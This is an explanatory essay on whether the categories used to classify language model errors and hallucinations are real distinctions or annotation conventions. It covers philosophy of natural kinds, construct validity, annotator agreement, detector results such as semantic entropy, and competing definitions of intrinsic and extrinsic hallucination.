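# Are the categories of language model error real distinctions or annotator conventions?

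## What an error taxonomy claims and how the claim can be tested

Researchers who study the mistakes of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually draw up an error taxonomy, which is a set of named categories with definitions. They sort a model's errors into the categories and report how often each type occurs. Some taxonomies cover hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Others cover faulty reasoning, or the ways in which software agents built on these models fail at a task. The frequencies then guide decisions about what to repair. Whether they are a good guide depends on whether the categories reflect differences in how models go wrong or only a labelling habit that annotators share.

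A model might plausibly write, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903." Curie shared the physics prize in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1911. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for spotting hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, has nine broad categories, and at least three of their names fit this error. It is a Temporal error because the year is wrong for that prize, an Entity error because the prize is wrong for that year, and a False Concatenation because the sentence combines parts of two true statements. An editor could correct either the year or the prize, and the wording doesn't favour either correction.

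When a model gives the wrong year for a prize, an annotator needs only the list of prizewinners to call the sentence false. Calling it a temporal error also implies that it belongs with other wrong dates, and that it probably shares their causes and can probably be caught and prevented in the same ways. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates four things that discussions of error types tend to conflate: the concrete mistakes; the categories researchers choose for them; the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly; and interventions, such as giving the model a Python interpreter. The paper treats the categories as a noisy proxy for the failure modes and acknowledges that nobody has independently measured how faithful the proxy is.

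Researchers want error categories to distinguish causes, but they define the categories by features of the text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who picked the dimensions that matter most for sorting hallucinations. The top choice, picked by 79.2%, was whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has. The second, picked by 75.0%, was whether the error arises from the training data or while the trained model is running. Yet existing taxonomies, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, define each category by the relation between the output and some reference. A label based on the text might still track a cause, but researchers have to show that it does.

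### Kinds and conventions

Philosophers have an old version of this problem, which concerns natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions found in nature, not ones that depend on what people want or do. Zinc is an example, but "culinary vegetables" is not, because that grouping, though not arbitrary, depends on what cooks want. The name "jade" covers two minerals, though many people would suppose it is one. A jeweller might separate jade from green glass all day without error, but this would not be evidence that jade is one substance.

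The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits error types best. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he argued that many natural kinds have no strict definition. Each is a cluster of properties that often occur together because certain mechanisms keep bringing them together. Members of a biological species, for example, share most of their anatomy and behaviour, partly because they interbreed, though any one animal may lack some of the traits. Because of these mechanisms, someone who has seen a few of the properties can expect the rest. Boyd contrasts "gene", whose definition scientists have to fit to what they find, with "fish fork", whose definition is largely arbitrary.

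A real type of language model error would come from a condition inside the model that has several effects at once. For example, if a fact were missing from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its answers would vary when someone repeated the question, a retrieved document would correct them, and the model's internal states would differ from those behind correct answers. Someone who recognised the type by one effect could predict the others. People could learn a conventional type from a guideline, apply it consistently and even find it useful, perhaps for sending each mistake to the right editor, but they could not use it to predict anything beyond its own definition.

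Many categories fall in between. Boyd's example is legal marriage in New York State, which depends partly on consent, a notion that is useful in psychological explanations, and partly on rules about who counts as clergy. The philosopher John Dupré, whose view the Encyclopedia describes, holds that there are countless ways to classify things that cut across one another, each legitimate for some theoretical interest. If he is right, two taxonomies could sort the same errors differently and both reflect real distinctions.

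Ian Hacking thought that groupings by family resemblance get their unity from people, not from nature. Boyd's paper answers his criticisms by arguing that in a great many cases the unity is causal. Neither position settles in advance whether "entity error" and "reasoning error" are real distinctions or annotator conventions. If Boyd is right, each category has to be investigated separately.

### Validating a label

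Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with traits that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a label or score measures the property it names. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore checks what else should be true if the test measures anxiety. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should be related to ambition. The anxiety interpretation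 remains tenable because a theory of anxiety can explain both why some of these measures correlate with the scores and why others don't.

Cronbach and Meehl called the system of lawlike connections around a property its nomological network, and they accepted a property as scientific only if some of those connections involve things people can observe. Similarly, anyone who claims that entity errors are a real type should say what else would be true of them if they were, and then check. Work on language model benchmarks uses the same ideas. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines whether test results correlate with tests for similar phenomena (convergent validity) and only with those (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge to some degree if they all measure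 mathematical reasoning. By the same logic, two independent methods of finding entity errors should flag mostly the same answers, and neither should flag wrong dates.

Human labels need not remain the final authority in this process. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer displaced touch as the standard for temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury column because it roughly matched what they felt. The column then proved more regular than touch, and after the kinetic theory of heat explained why, touch became minor evidence. A measurement taken inside a model could one day take precedence over annotators' labels in the same way, though it would first need a comparable record. Cronbach and Meehl also treat validity as a matter of degree, to be stated as definitely as possible.

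The evidence for or against an error taxonomy is whether people agree on its labels, whether its categories overlap, whether the error types respond differently to detection and repair, and whether they have different causes inside the model.

### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people working independently give the same item the same label. The raw percentage is misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two people who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally likely categories and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement rises when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of the items belong to one of two categories and both people label at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of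 the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

Kappa corrects for this. With A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement that chance would produce,

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e).

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

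Suppose that two annotators sort 100 errors into "entity" and "other", and that each of them chooses "entity" 80 times:

| | Second annotator: entity | Second annotator: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: entity | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First annotator: other | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 items, so A_o is 0.80. If each had used the same number of each label but assigned them at random, both would have chosen "entity" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "other" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes A_e 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Despite the 80% agreement, the second annotator chose "other" for only 10 of the 20 errors that the first labeled "other".

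Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common each label is. If both annotators had used each label 50 times and still agreed on 80 items, kappa would have been 0.60. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each animal was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every verdict was "yes". Rebalancing the data without changing the number of agreements raised kappa to 0.77. The paper also calls the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "slight" or "good", somewhat arbitrary. All of this concerns Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss's version handles more by taking the share of agreeing pairs on each item and estimating chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

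An agreement figure also depends on what counts as one item. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reanalysed 154 texts in which several annotators had highlighted the hallucinated parts. They scored each annotator against the majority of the others on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same highlights, the average was 0.288 when only identical boundaries counted as a match and 0.653 when the score measured how many characters overlapped.

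High agreement shows that annotators have absorbed the same guideline. Artstein and Poesio treat that as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The caution applies at least as much to judge models, language models that label outputs in place of people, because two judges trained on similar text may well have similar biases. It also applies to agreement between research teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) condensed more than sixty named categories from 27 papers on AI agents into six clusters and argued that convergence across separate annotation efforts is better evidence of validity than any one team's internal consistency. It is better evidence, but perhaps not by much, because the convergence depends on which categories were treated as equivalent in the synthesis, and teams with a common background who read similar transcripts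 could converge on a convention.

Annotators tend to agree less on an error's type than on whether there is an error at all. This may be because the scheme is bad, or because the difference between types is real but isn't visible in the text. The sentence about Curie, for example, could come from a model whose weights strongly associate the chemistry prize with 1903, or from one that gives 1911 on most attempts and got it wrong this time. An annotator who sees only the sentence can't tell which, however good the guidelines are.

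### Overlap between categories

If one error fits several definitions, the error alone does not determine which label it gets. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, lets its classifier assign one or more of six categories to a failed run and counts the run once under each. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instructs its annotator, itself a language model, to choose exactly one category and to prefer the primary failure to any secondary detail. Choosing one label removes the overlap from the results, but the errors still fit several definitions. It also requires a tie-break rule, which picks one label when several fit, and that rule affects the counts. For example, the Curie sentence is a temporal error if a guideline tells annotators to check dates before names, and an entity error if the order is reversed.

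How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. They can be very common, as in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), where categories co-occurred on 50.1% of failures. A scheme may appear free of overlap because the instructions for building it required that. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) prompts a language model to build a taxonomy with a limited number of categories that neither overlap nor contradict each other. The model may well find clearly separated groups in the data under those constraints, but the separation is then weak evidence about the errors themselves.

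Belikova and Rykov compared the label sets of current hallucination benchmarks and found recurring many-to-many correspondences. For example, one benchmark splits into "Invented" and "Unverifiable" roughly what another labels "Out-of-Article". Benchmark designers chose to draw these boundaries in different places, which also raises doubt about whether the categories are real distinctions.

Still, overlap alone doesn't show that a category isn't real. Some philosophers require that natural kinds never shade into one another, a standard that chemical elements meet but species do not. Boyd points out that new species arise through intermediate populations, so a definition that assigned every animal to exactly one species would misdescribe evolution. Overlap casts doubt on error categories only when one fault fits several descriptions, as the fault in the Curie sentence fits three. A long answer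 with an invented quotation in one line and an arithmetic slip in another has two separate faults, much as a patient can have influenza and a broken wrist. Labels applied to whole answers don't distinguish between these cases.

### Detection and repair

A label that predicts something beyond its definition should make a practical difference. For example, a given detector might easily catch one type of error but miss nearly all errors of another type, or a repair might remove one type without affecting the other.

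The usual measure for detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so even a good AUROC doesn't determine the score above which a user should flag an answer as an error.

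Semantic entropy is a detector that matters for the question of types, because its designers built it for one type in particular. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, which it decides by checking whether each answer entails the other. It then adds up the probability p(C) of each group C and computes the entropy

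H = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

Rephrasing doesn't raise the entropy, H, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group. If seven of ten answers about the year of Curie's chemistry prize are 1911 and three are 1903, H is about 0.61 in natural logarithms, using the shares as estimates of the probabilities. If all ten answers are 1903, H is zero and the detector misses a confident error.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, against 0.691 for entropy computed without regard to meaning. All of the models are now several generations old. In one case, however, the step that groups answers by meaning separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so the method indicated uncertainty where there was none. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that small changes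 to the model can shift the underlying probabilities a good deal.

Farquhar and colleagues consider it unhelpful to use the one word "hallucination" for confabulations, consistent errors learned from bad training data, lies told for reward and systematic failures of reasoning, because the mechanisms differ even when the outputs look alike. A companion post by the same Oxford group, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), adds that the errors other than confabulations need different solutions. The view is plausible, but the AUROC figures only partly support it. The experiments scored detection of wrong answers in general, without separate labels for confabulations. The definition of a confabulation also refers to variation across random seeds, which is nearly what the detector measures, so success at detecting confabulations cannot by itself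 show that they form a kind. They would form a kind only if arbitrary errors shared some further property that consistent errors lack.

Detection can also differ between error types because one type contains harder questions or longer answers, or comes from a different source. Belikova and Rykov warn that benchmarks with artificially inserted errors can carry traces of the insertion method. If researchers create entity errors by swapping names in correct text and collect reasoning errors from real model output, a detector that behaves differently on the two may be responding to the swapping.

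Repairs are an even less precise test. *The Architecture of Errors* observes that a single intervention typically reaches several categories at once, so a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause. A remedy that works on one type of error and fails on another is more informative. Even then, the total number of wrong answers matters, because a repair may lower the count for one label only by shifting errors into a neighbouring category. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem, in which coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork.

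### Causes inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states or from the activity of individual neurons. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden states, mark which answers were wrong, fit the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. Probes can also predict other properties. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids the need to sample many.

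The interesting experiment for a taxonomy is to train a probe on one type of error and test it on another. Good transfer suggests that the two types share something inside the model, while poor transfer suggests a difference but needs a baseline. As one of their comparison methods, Farquhar and colleagues used a probe that predicted from the final hidden state whether an answer was right. It performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. A researcher who finds that a probe trained on entity errors fails on reasoning errors therefore has to show that the drop is larger than a change of dataset alone would cause.

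Even a probe that transfers well shows only that the information is present. The model's later computation may never use it, and the probe may be detecting something that accompanies the error, such as an obscure topic. Researchers can address this weakness with causal interventions, in which they change or block part of the computation, for instance by silencing a group of neurons or replacing a hidden state with one saved from another run, and see how the output changes. Cronbach and Meehl ranked retesting after an experimental intervention above retesting after uncontrolled events. In one example they cite, brain surgery impaired patients' performance on Stanley Porteus's maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. Porteus took this as evidence that the maze test was the better measure of planning. An operation that lowered every score would not have distinguished the tests. Similarly,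 silencing neurons provides little evidence about types unless it changes one type of error without affecting the other type or the correct answers.

A successful intervention does not always identify the original cause of an error, because a large enough change to a hidden state can correct a wrong answer whatever made it wrong. The altered state may also be unlike any that occurs in normal use, and a result from one model may not hold in another. Even when interventions do identify the causes, these may not match the labels. Half of the "entity errors" might come from facts that the weights lack and half from facts that they contain but that the model failed to use. The category would then cover two different kinds of error, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

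## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A standard taxonomy divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the model's source text, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source text neither supports nor contradicts. Researchers have kept these names but changed what they compare the output with, so the same error can be extrinsic in one paper and intrinsic in another.

### From the source document to the training data

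The distinction comes from work on systems that restate a given text, such as summarisers. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), Maynez and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji and colleagues, 2022) defined hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and defined both types in relation to that source. If an article places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of Africa, a summary that places it in a mountain range contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the river's length contains an extrinsic one, even if the length is right. FRANK, a scheme for labelling errors in summaries, has a similar category called "out of article".

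Chatbots often answer without a source document, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different pair of categories. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. One example in the survey is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the rest of the answer, as when a model answers a question instead of translating it, misreports a document or contradicts its own working. An error can fall under both categories, because the first concerns the world and the second mostly concerns the input.

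*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, returned to the older names but changed what they mean, although three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier survey. Extrinsic now describes output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic describes output that is inconsistent with the input. The new definitions are meant to separate hallucination from factual error. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date, but *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user asks about an invented bookstore in Hong Kong and the model praises its collection of novels, that is an extrinsic hallucination.

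The new definitions also moved the boundary between the types. Bang and colleagues count content as intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it, so an unsupported addition to a summary, the original case of an extrinsic hallucination, is now intrinsic. If the addition also disagrees with the training data, it seems to meet both definitions. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models were trained on it.

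Liu and colleagues try to cover all of these definitions with one. They start from a reference world model W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible interaction histories, and R is the set of rules that say which combinations are admissible. A view function selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x, and a conflict policy P says which source wins when sources disagree. Together these assign each claim c a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

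y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over real-world facts, but not if the facts do. The definition usefully requires benchmark designers to state which policy they assume.

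However, it does not easily accommodate the original extrinsic type. A detail that the source doesn't mention has the value "unknown", so it isn't a hallucination unless a rule treats the source as complete and anything it omits as false. Under such a rule, the detail gets the same value as a contradiction, and the difference between the two types disappears.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example that can be used to compare the definitions. A passage dates the founding of Google to 2001, but the model gives the correct year, 1998. The table applies each definition to this case and three variations.

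| Case | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage gives 2001, summary gives 1998 | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic | Hallucination if the passage takes precedence, none if facts do |
| Passage gives no year, summary adds 1998 | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic | None, unless the passage counts as complete |
| Passage gives no year, summary adds 2001 | Extrinsic | Faithfulness and factuality | Intrinsic, arguably also extrinsic | Hallucination if facts count or the passage counts as complete |
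| No passage, answer gives 2001 | Not covered | Factuality | Extrinsic | Hallucination |

Hajji and colleagues use the example to argue against the split between factuality and faithfulness, which they say would automatically treat a factually correct answer as faithful. But under Huang and colleagues' scheme, a summary that contradicts its document is unfaithful even if it is factually correct. The definitions differ more on additions, in the second and third rows. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this exact case, but they do count it as a context inconsistency when a model makes a nurse female although the context doesn't mention gender.

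In both of the first two rows, the model may have recalled 1998 from its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights. The two summaries get different labels under the original definitions only because the passages differ. None of the four schemes uses information about the model itself, unlike a definition that reserves "hallucination" for confident errors.

### A logical version

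van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, shows how far schemes can disagree about very simple text. Suppose a program has to express that x is a restaurant, that it serves Italian food and that its prices are low, and it writes "x is a veggie restaurant". A scheme by Dušek and Kasner (2020) finds both a hallucination, because the output doesn't follow from the input, and an omission, because the input doesn't follow from the output. Ji and colleagues' scheme finds an extrinsic hallucination, and one by Thomson and Reiter (2020) finds a word error. Even a single scheme can leave room for choice. Under Thomson and Reiter's, "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" could be a word error or a non-checkable statement.

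van Deemter also objects that "extrinsic" merges two logically different cases. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" keeps all the input and adds a detail, whereas "x is a veggie restaurant" adds the same detail and drops the cuisine and the price. The proposed replacement sorts mismatches by what follows from what, with ⊨ for "entails":

| Relation | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
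| Input ⊨ output, but not the reverse | Output too weak | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| Output ⊨ input, but not the reverse | Output too strong | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
| Neither entails the other, and they are compatible | Independent | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| Input ⊨ not-output | Contradiction | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

If neither text contradicts itself, these four cases and a perfect match cover every possibility without overlap. The last row is the original intrinsic type, and the two rows above it are the original extrinsic type. Vague language is still a problem because it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. The scheme also ignores subject matter, so "The cat is on the mat" belongs in the same row as "x is a veggie restaurant".

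The approach is hardest to apply to open questions, where only the training data could count as the input. Van Deemter notes that training data tend to contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Taken literally, then, the approach implies that every answer follows from the training data. Bang and colleagues avoid this by accepting any answer that some part of the data supports. As a result, a model that accurately repeats a popular falsehood from the data is not hallucinating.

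### How people apply the labels

In practice, annotators often work with much looser definitions. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and another defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual". In 11 cases the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked the output against, which is what separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. Only eight evaluations reported all ten details the reviewers looked for, such as the guidelines, the number of annotators and their pay.

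Twenty-seven of the 64 did not report inter-annotator agreement. Of the 37 that did, the reviewers rated agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that researchers who find poor agreement tend not to report it. If so, the published figures overstate how well annotators agree.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) selected 400 real chatbot conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Three trained annotators independently labelled the same 200 conversations, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.591 for whether an answer contained a hallucination at all. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. The annotators also sorted the hallucinations into three categories, but the description of the annotation gives no kappa for category, which is the figure that matters most for the taxonomy.

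The three categories were conflict with the user's input (85 cases), conflict with the context (9) and conflict with facts (157). Conflict with the user's input corresponds only roughly to intrinsic hallucination. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug's effects instead. The annotators labeled this an input-conflicting hallucination, though the reply evades the question and need not contain anything false.

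Ren and colleagues also asked six language models to sort the 251 hallucinations. The best, Gemma-3-27B, reached a weighted F1 score (an average over categories that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 69.9%, but it identified none of the context-conflicting cases. Since most cases are fact-conflicting, always choosing that label would score about 48%. These models are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may well do better.

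Some disagreement about whether a text contains a hallucination is probably unavoidable. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes a basketball report which said that a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination because some took the word to mean three players and others two. Another report said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination because it misleads the reader. Read literally, however, the sentence is supported by the match data, so it would be neither an intrinsic nor an extrinsic hallucination. People who disagree about whether a sentence is a hallucination can't agree on its type either.

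### Whether detectors separate the types

Even a poorly applied label could mark a real difference if detectors performed differently on the two types. Hajji and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They defined "extrinsic" relative to the training data and credited that definition to Ji and colleagues, whose survey instead defined it relative to the source.

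Their extrinsic tests came from HalluLens and consisted of factual questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. The intrinsic tests all included a passage. Some passages lacked the answer, some contradicted well-known facts that the model was supposed to set aside, and some contradicted themselves. An automatic scorer scored most answers, and people scored those about nonexistent things.

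One of the detectors was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Another group relied on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it computes the next one. These detectors build on an algorithm called RAUQ, which keeps a running confidence c_t for each token t of the answer:

c_t = α p_t + (1 − α) a_t c_(t−1).

Here p_t is the probability the model gave the token, a_t is an attention weight, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A layer's uncertainty is the average of −log c_t over the answer, and the detector's score is the highest uncertainty of any layer. In the original algorithm, a_t is the attention from each token to the one before it. Hajji and colleagues replaced this with the average attention to the input, reasoning that a model that attends little to the passage is probably relying on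 its parametric knowledge.

Semantic entropy performed best on the extrinsic tests, and the detectors that average attention over the input, or over all earlier tokens, performed best on the intrinsic ones. Hajji and colleagues chart these results, but the only exact figures they give for a single test are for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 on that test, slightly worse than guessing, against 0.722 for attention to the input. Their explanation is that a model without the relevant fact gives varying answers, whereas a contradictory passage leads it to the same wrong answer each time. If that were generally true, the labels would predict whether a model's answers vary, which is not part of their definitions.

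The comparison is seriously confounded because the two types came from different datasets and tasks. Every intrinsic question had a passage and no extrinsic question did, so the detectors may have responded to the presence of a passage. Hajji and colleagues also combined items from several datasets before computing AUROC, which lets a detector score well by recognising the dataset. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions wrong in one dataset and 20 of 100 in another. A detector that only tells the datasets apart would have an AUROC of 0.85. Hajji and colleagues observe that one attention score distinguished unanswerable questions from questions in other datasets better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the unanswerable questions.

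The Qwen figures come from a single dataset, so pooling can't explain them. But Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they tested on, an advantage that semantic entropy didn't have.

The formula itself raises a further doubt. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over m input tokens cannot exceed 1/m. With a 200-token passage that is 0.005, and c_t is then almost equal to α p_t. If c_1 is p_1, as in the original algorithm, the score for an answer of T tokens is roughly

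average of −log p_t + ((T − 1)/T) × log(1/α).

The first term ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer is. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.504 on the same data. The second term depends only on the answer's length. When α is 0.5, it is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.35 for two tokens and 0.62 for ten. Some of the apparent benefit of attention may therefore come from answer length.

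### The same responses, both types

A better test would keep the dataset fixed and vary only the type. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, come close to this. They evaluated 46 detectors on three older models, using three HalluLens tasks and RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents in which people marked the unsupported parts. These are the AUROC figures for semantic entropy and the original RAUQ on two of the models:

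| Test | Type | Semantic entropy, Llama-2 7B / 13B | RAUQ, Llama-2 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Intrinsic | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.35 |
| Short Wikipedia answers | Extrinsic | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| Long Wikipedia answers | Extrinsic | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Nonexistent things | Extrinsic | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.27 |

Semantic entropy again fails on the intrinsic test, but it is also close to guessing on the questions about nonexistent things, which Hajji and colleagues count as extrinsic. For the 7B model, its results vary almost as much within the extrinsic type as between the two types. RAUQ does worse than guessing on RAGTruth, although it reached 0.709 on the self-contradictory passages in the Qwen experiment. A different attention-based score reached 0.65 and 0.69 on RAGTruth, so attention may still carry information about errors of this kind.

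The RAGTruth annotators also recorded whether each unsupported part conflicted with the document or was baseless, meaning the document offered no evidence for it. These labels closely match the original intrinsic and extrinsic types, though Agnimo and colleagues, who follow the HalluLens definitions, treat all of RAGTruth as intrinsic. They ranked 45 detectors by AUROC on each label, using the same 1,959 responses per model. The two rankings had correlations of 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93 for the three models, where 1 means an identical order. When they kept the model fixed and changed the dataset, the average agreement between rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13. This second comparison used a different coefficient, Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower values, but not by enough to explain the gap. The best detector seems to depend far more on the dataset than on whether an error contradicts the document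 or adds to it.

The correlations are high partly because the two types of error overlap. Between 41% and 59% of the responses with a conflict also contained baseless information, and Agnimo and colleagues counted those responses under both labels. Length also contributes, since a longer response has more room for errors of either type. For Llama-2 13B, token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth, better than any of the detectors.

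There is also some evidence that the two types are separate, but it is weak because the result depends on the measure. When Agnimo and colleagues considered how much of each response was wrong, and measured how much quality improved after they discarded the most uncertain responses, the correlations between the rankings turned negative, ranging from −0.12 to −0.56. The correlations remained positive, ranging from 0.18 to 0.72, when the rankings were based on how well a detector's score correlated with the share of wrong tokens.

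For now, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination looks mostly like a convention about which reference to check. The convention is useful because a reader can check a summary against its document but needs other sources to check an answer the model gives from memory. There could still be a deeper difference under the HalluLens definitions, since no experiment here compares the two types on the same facts. Researchers could test for this by asking one model for the founding year of many companies, first without a passage and then with passages that give the right year, a wrong year or no year. If semantic entropy still detected the errors made without a passage and missed those made with one, the difficulty of the facts could not explain the result.

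## Types of factual error in summaries and long answers

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic describe how a statement relates to its source. Finer taxonomies classify errors by which part of the statement is wrong, such as a person, a verb or a date. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) proposed an early one for machine-written news summaries in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They took their categories from linguistics, which divides a simple statement into a predicate (what happened), its main participants and its circumstances, such as time and place, any of which can be wrong. The remaining categories cover content that readers can't check against the article and faulty links between statements.

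One short text about vaccines illustrates all seven types. According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce it, scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and finally run successful trials. They think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

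| Type | What is wrong | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The predicate | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | A main participant | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say" a vaccine is unlikely this year, with no earlier mention of scientists |
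| Discourse link | The order or logic that connects statements | The successful trials come before the DNA sequencing |
| Out of article | The article doesn't contain the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

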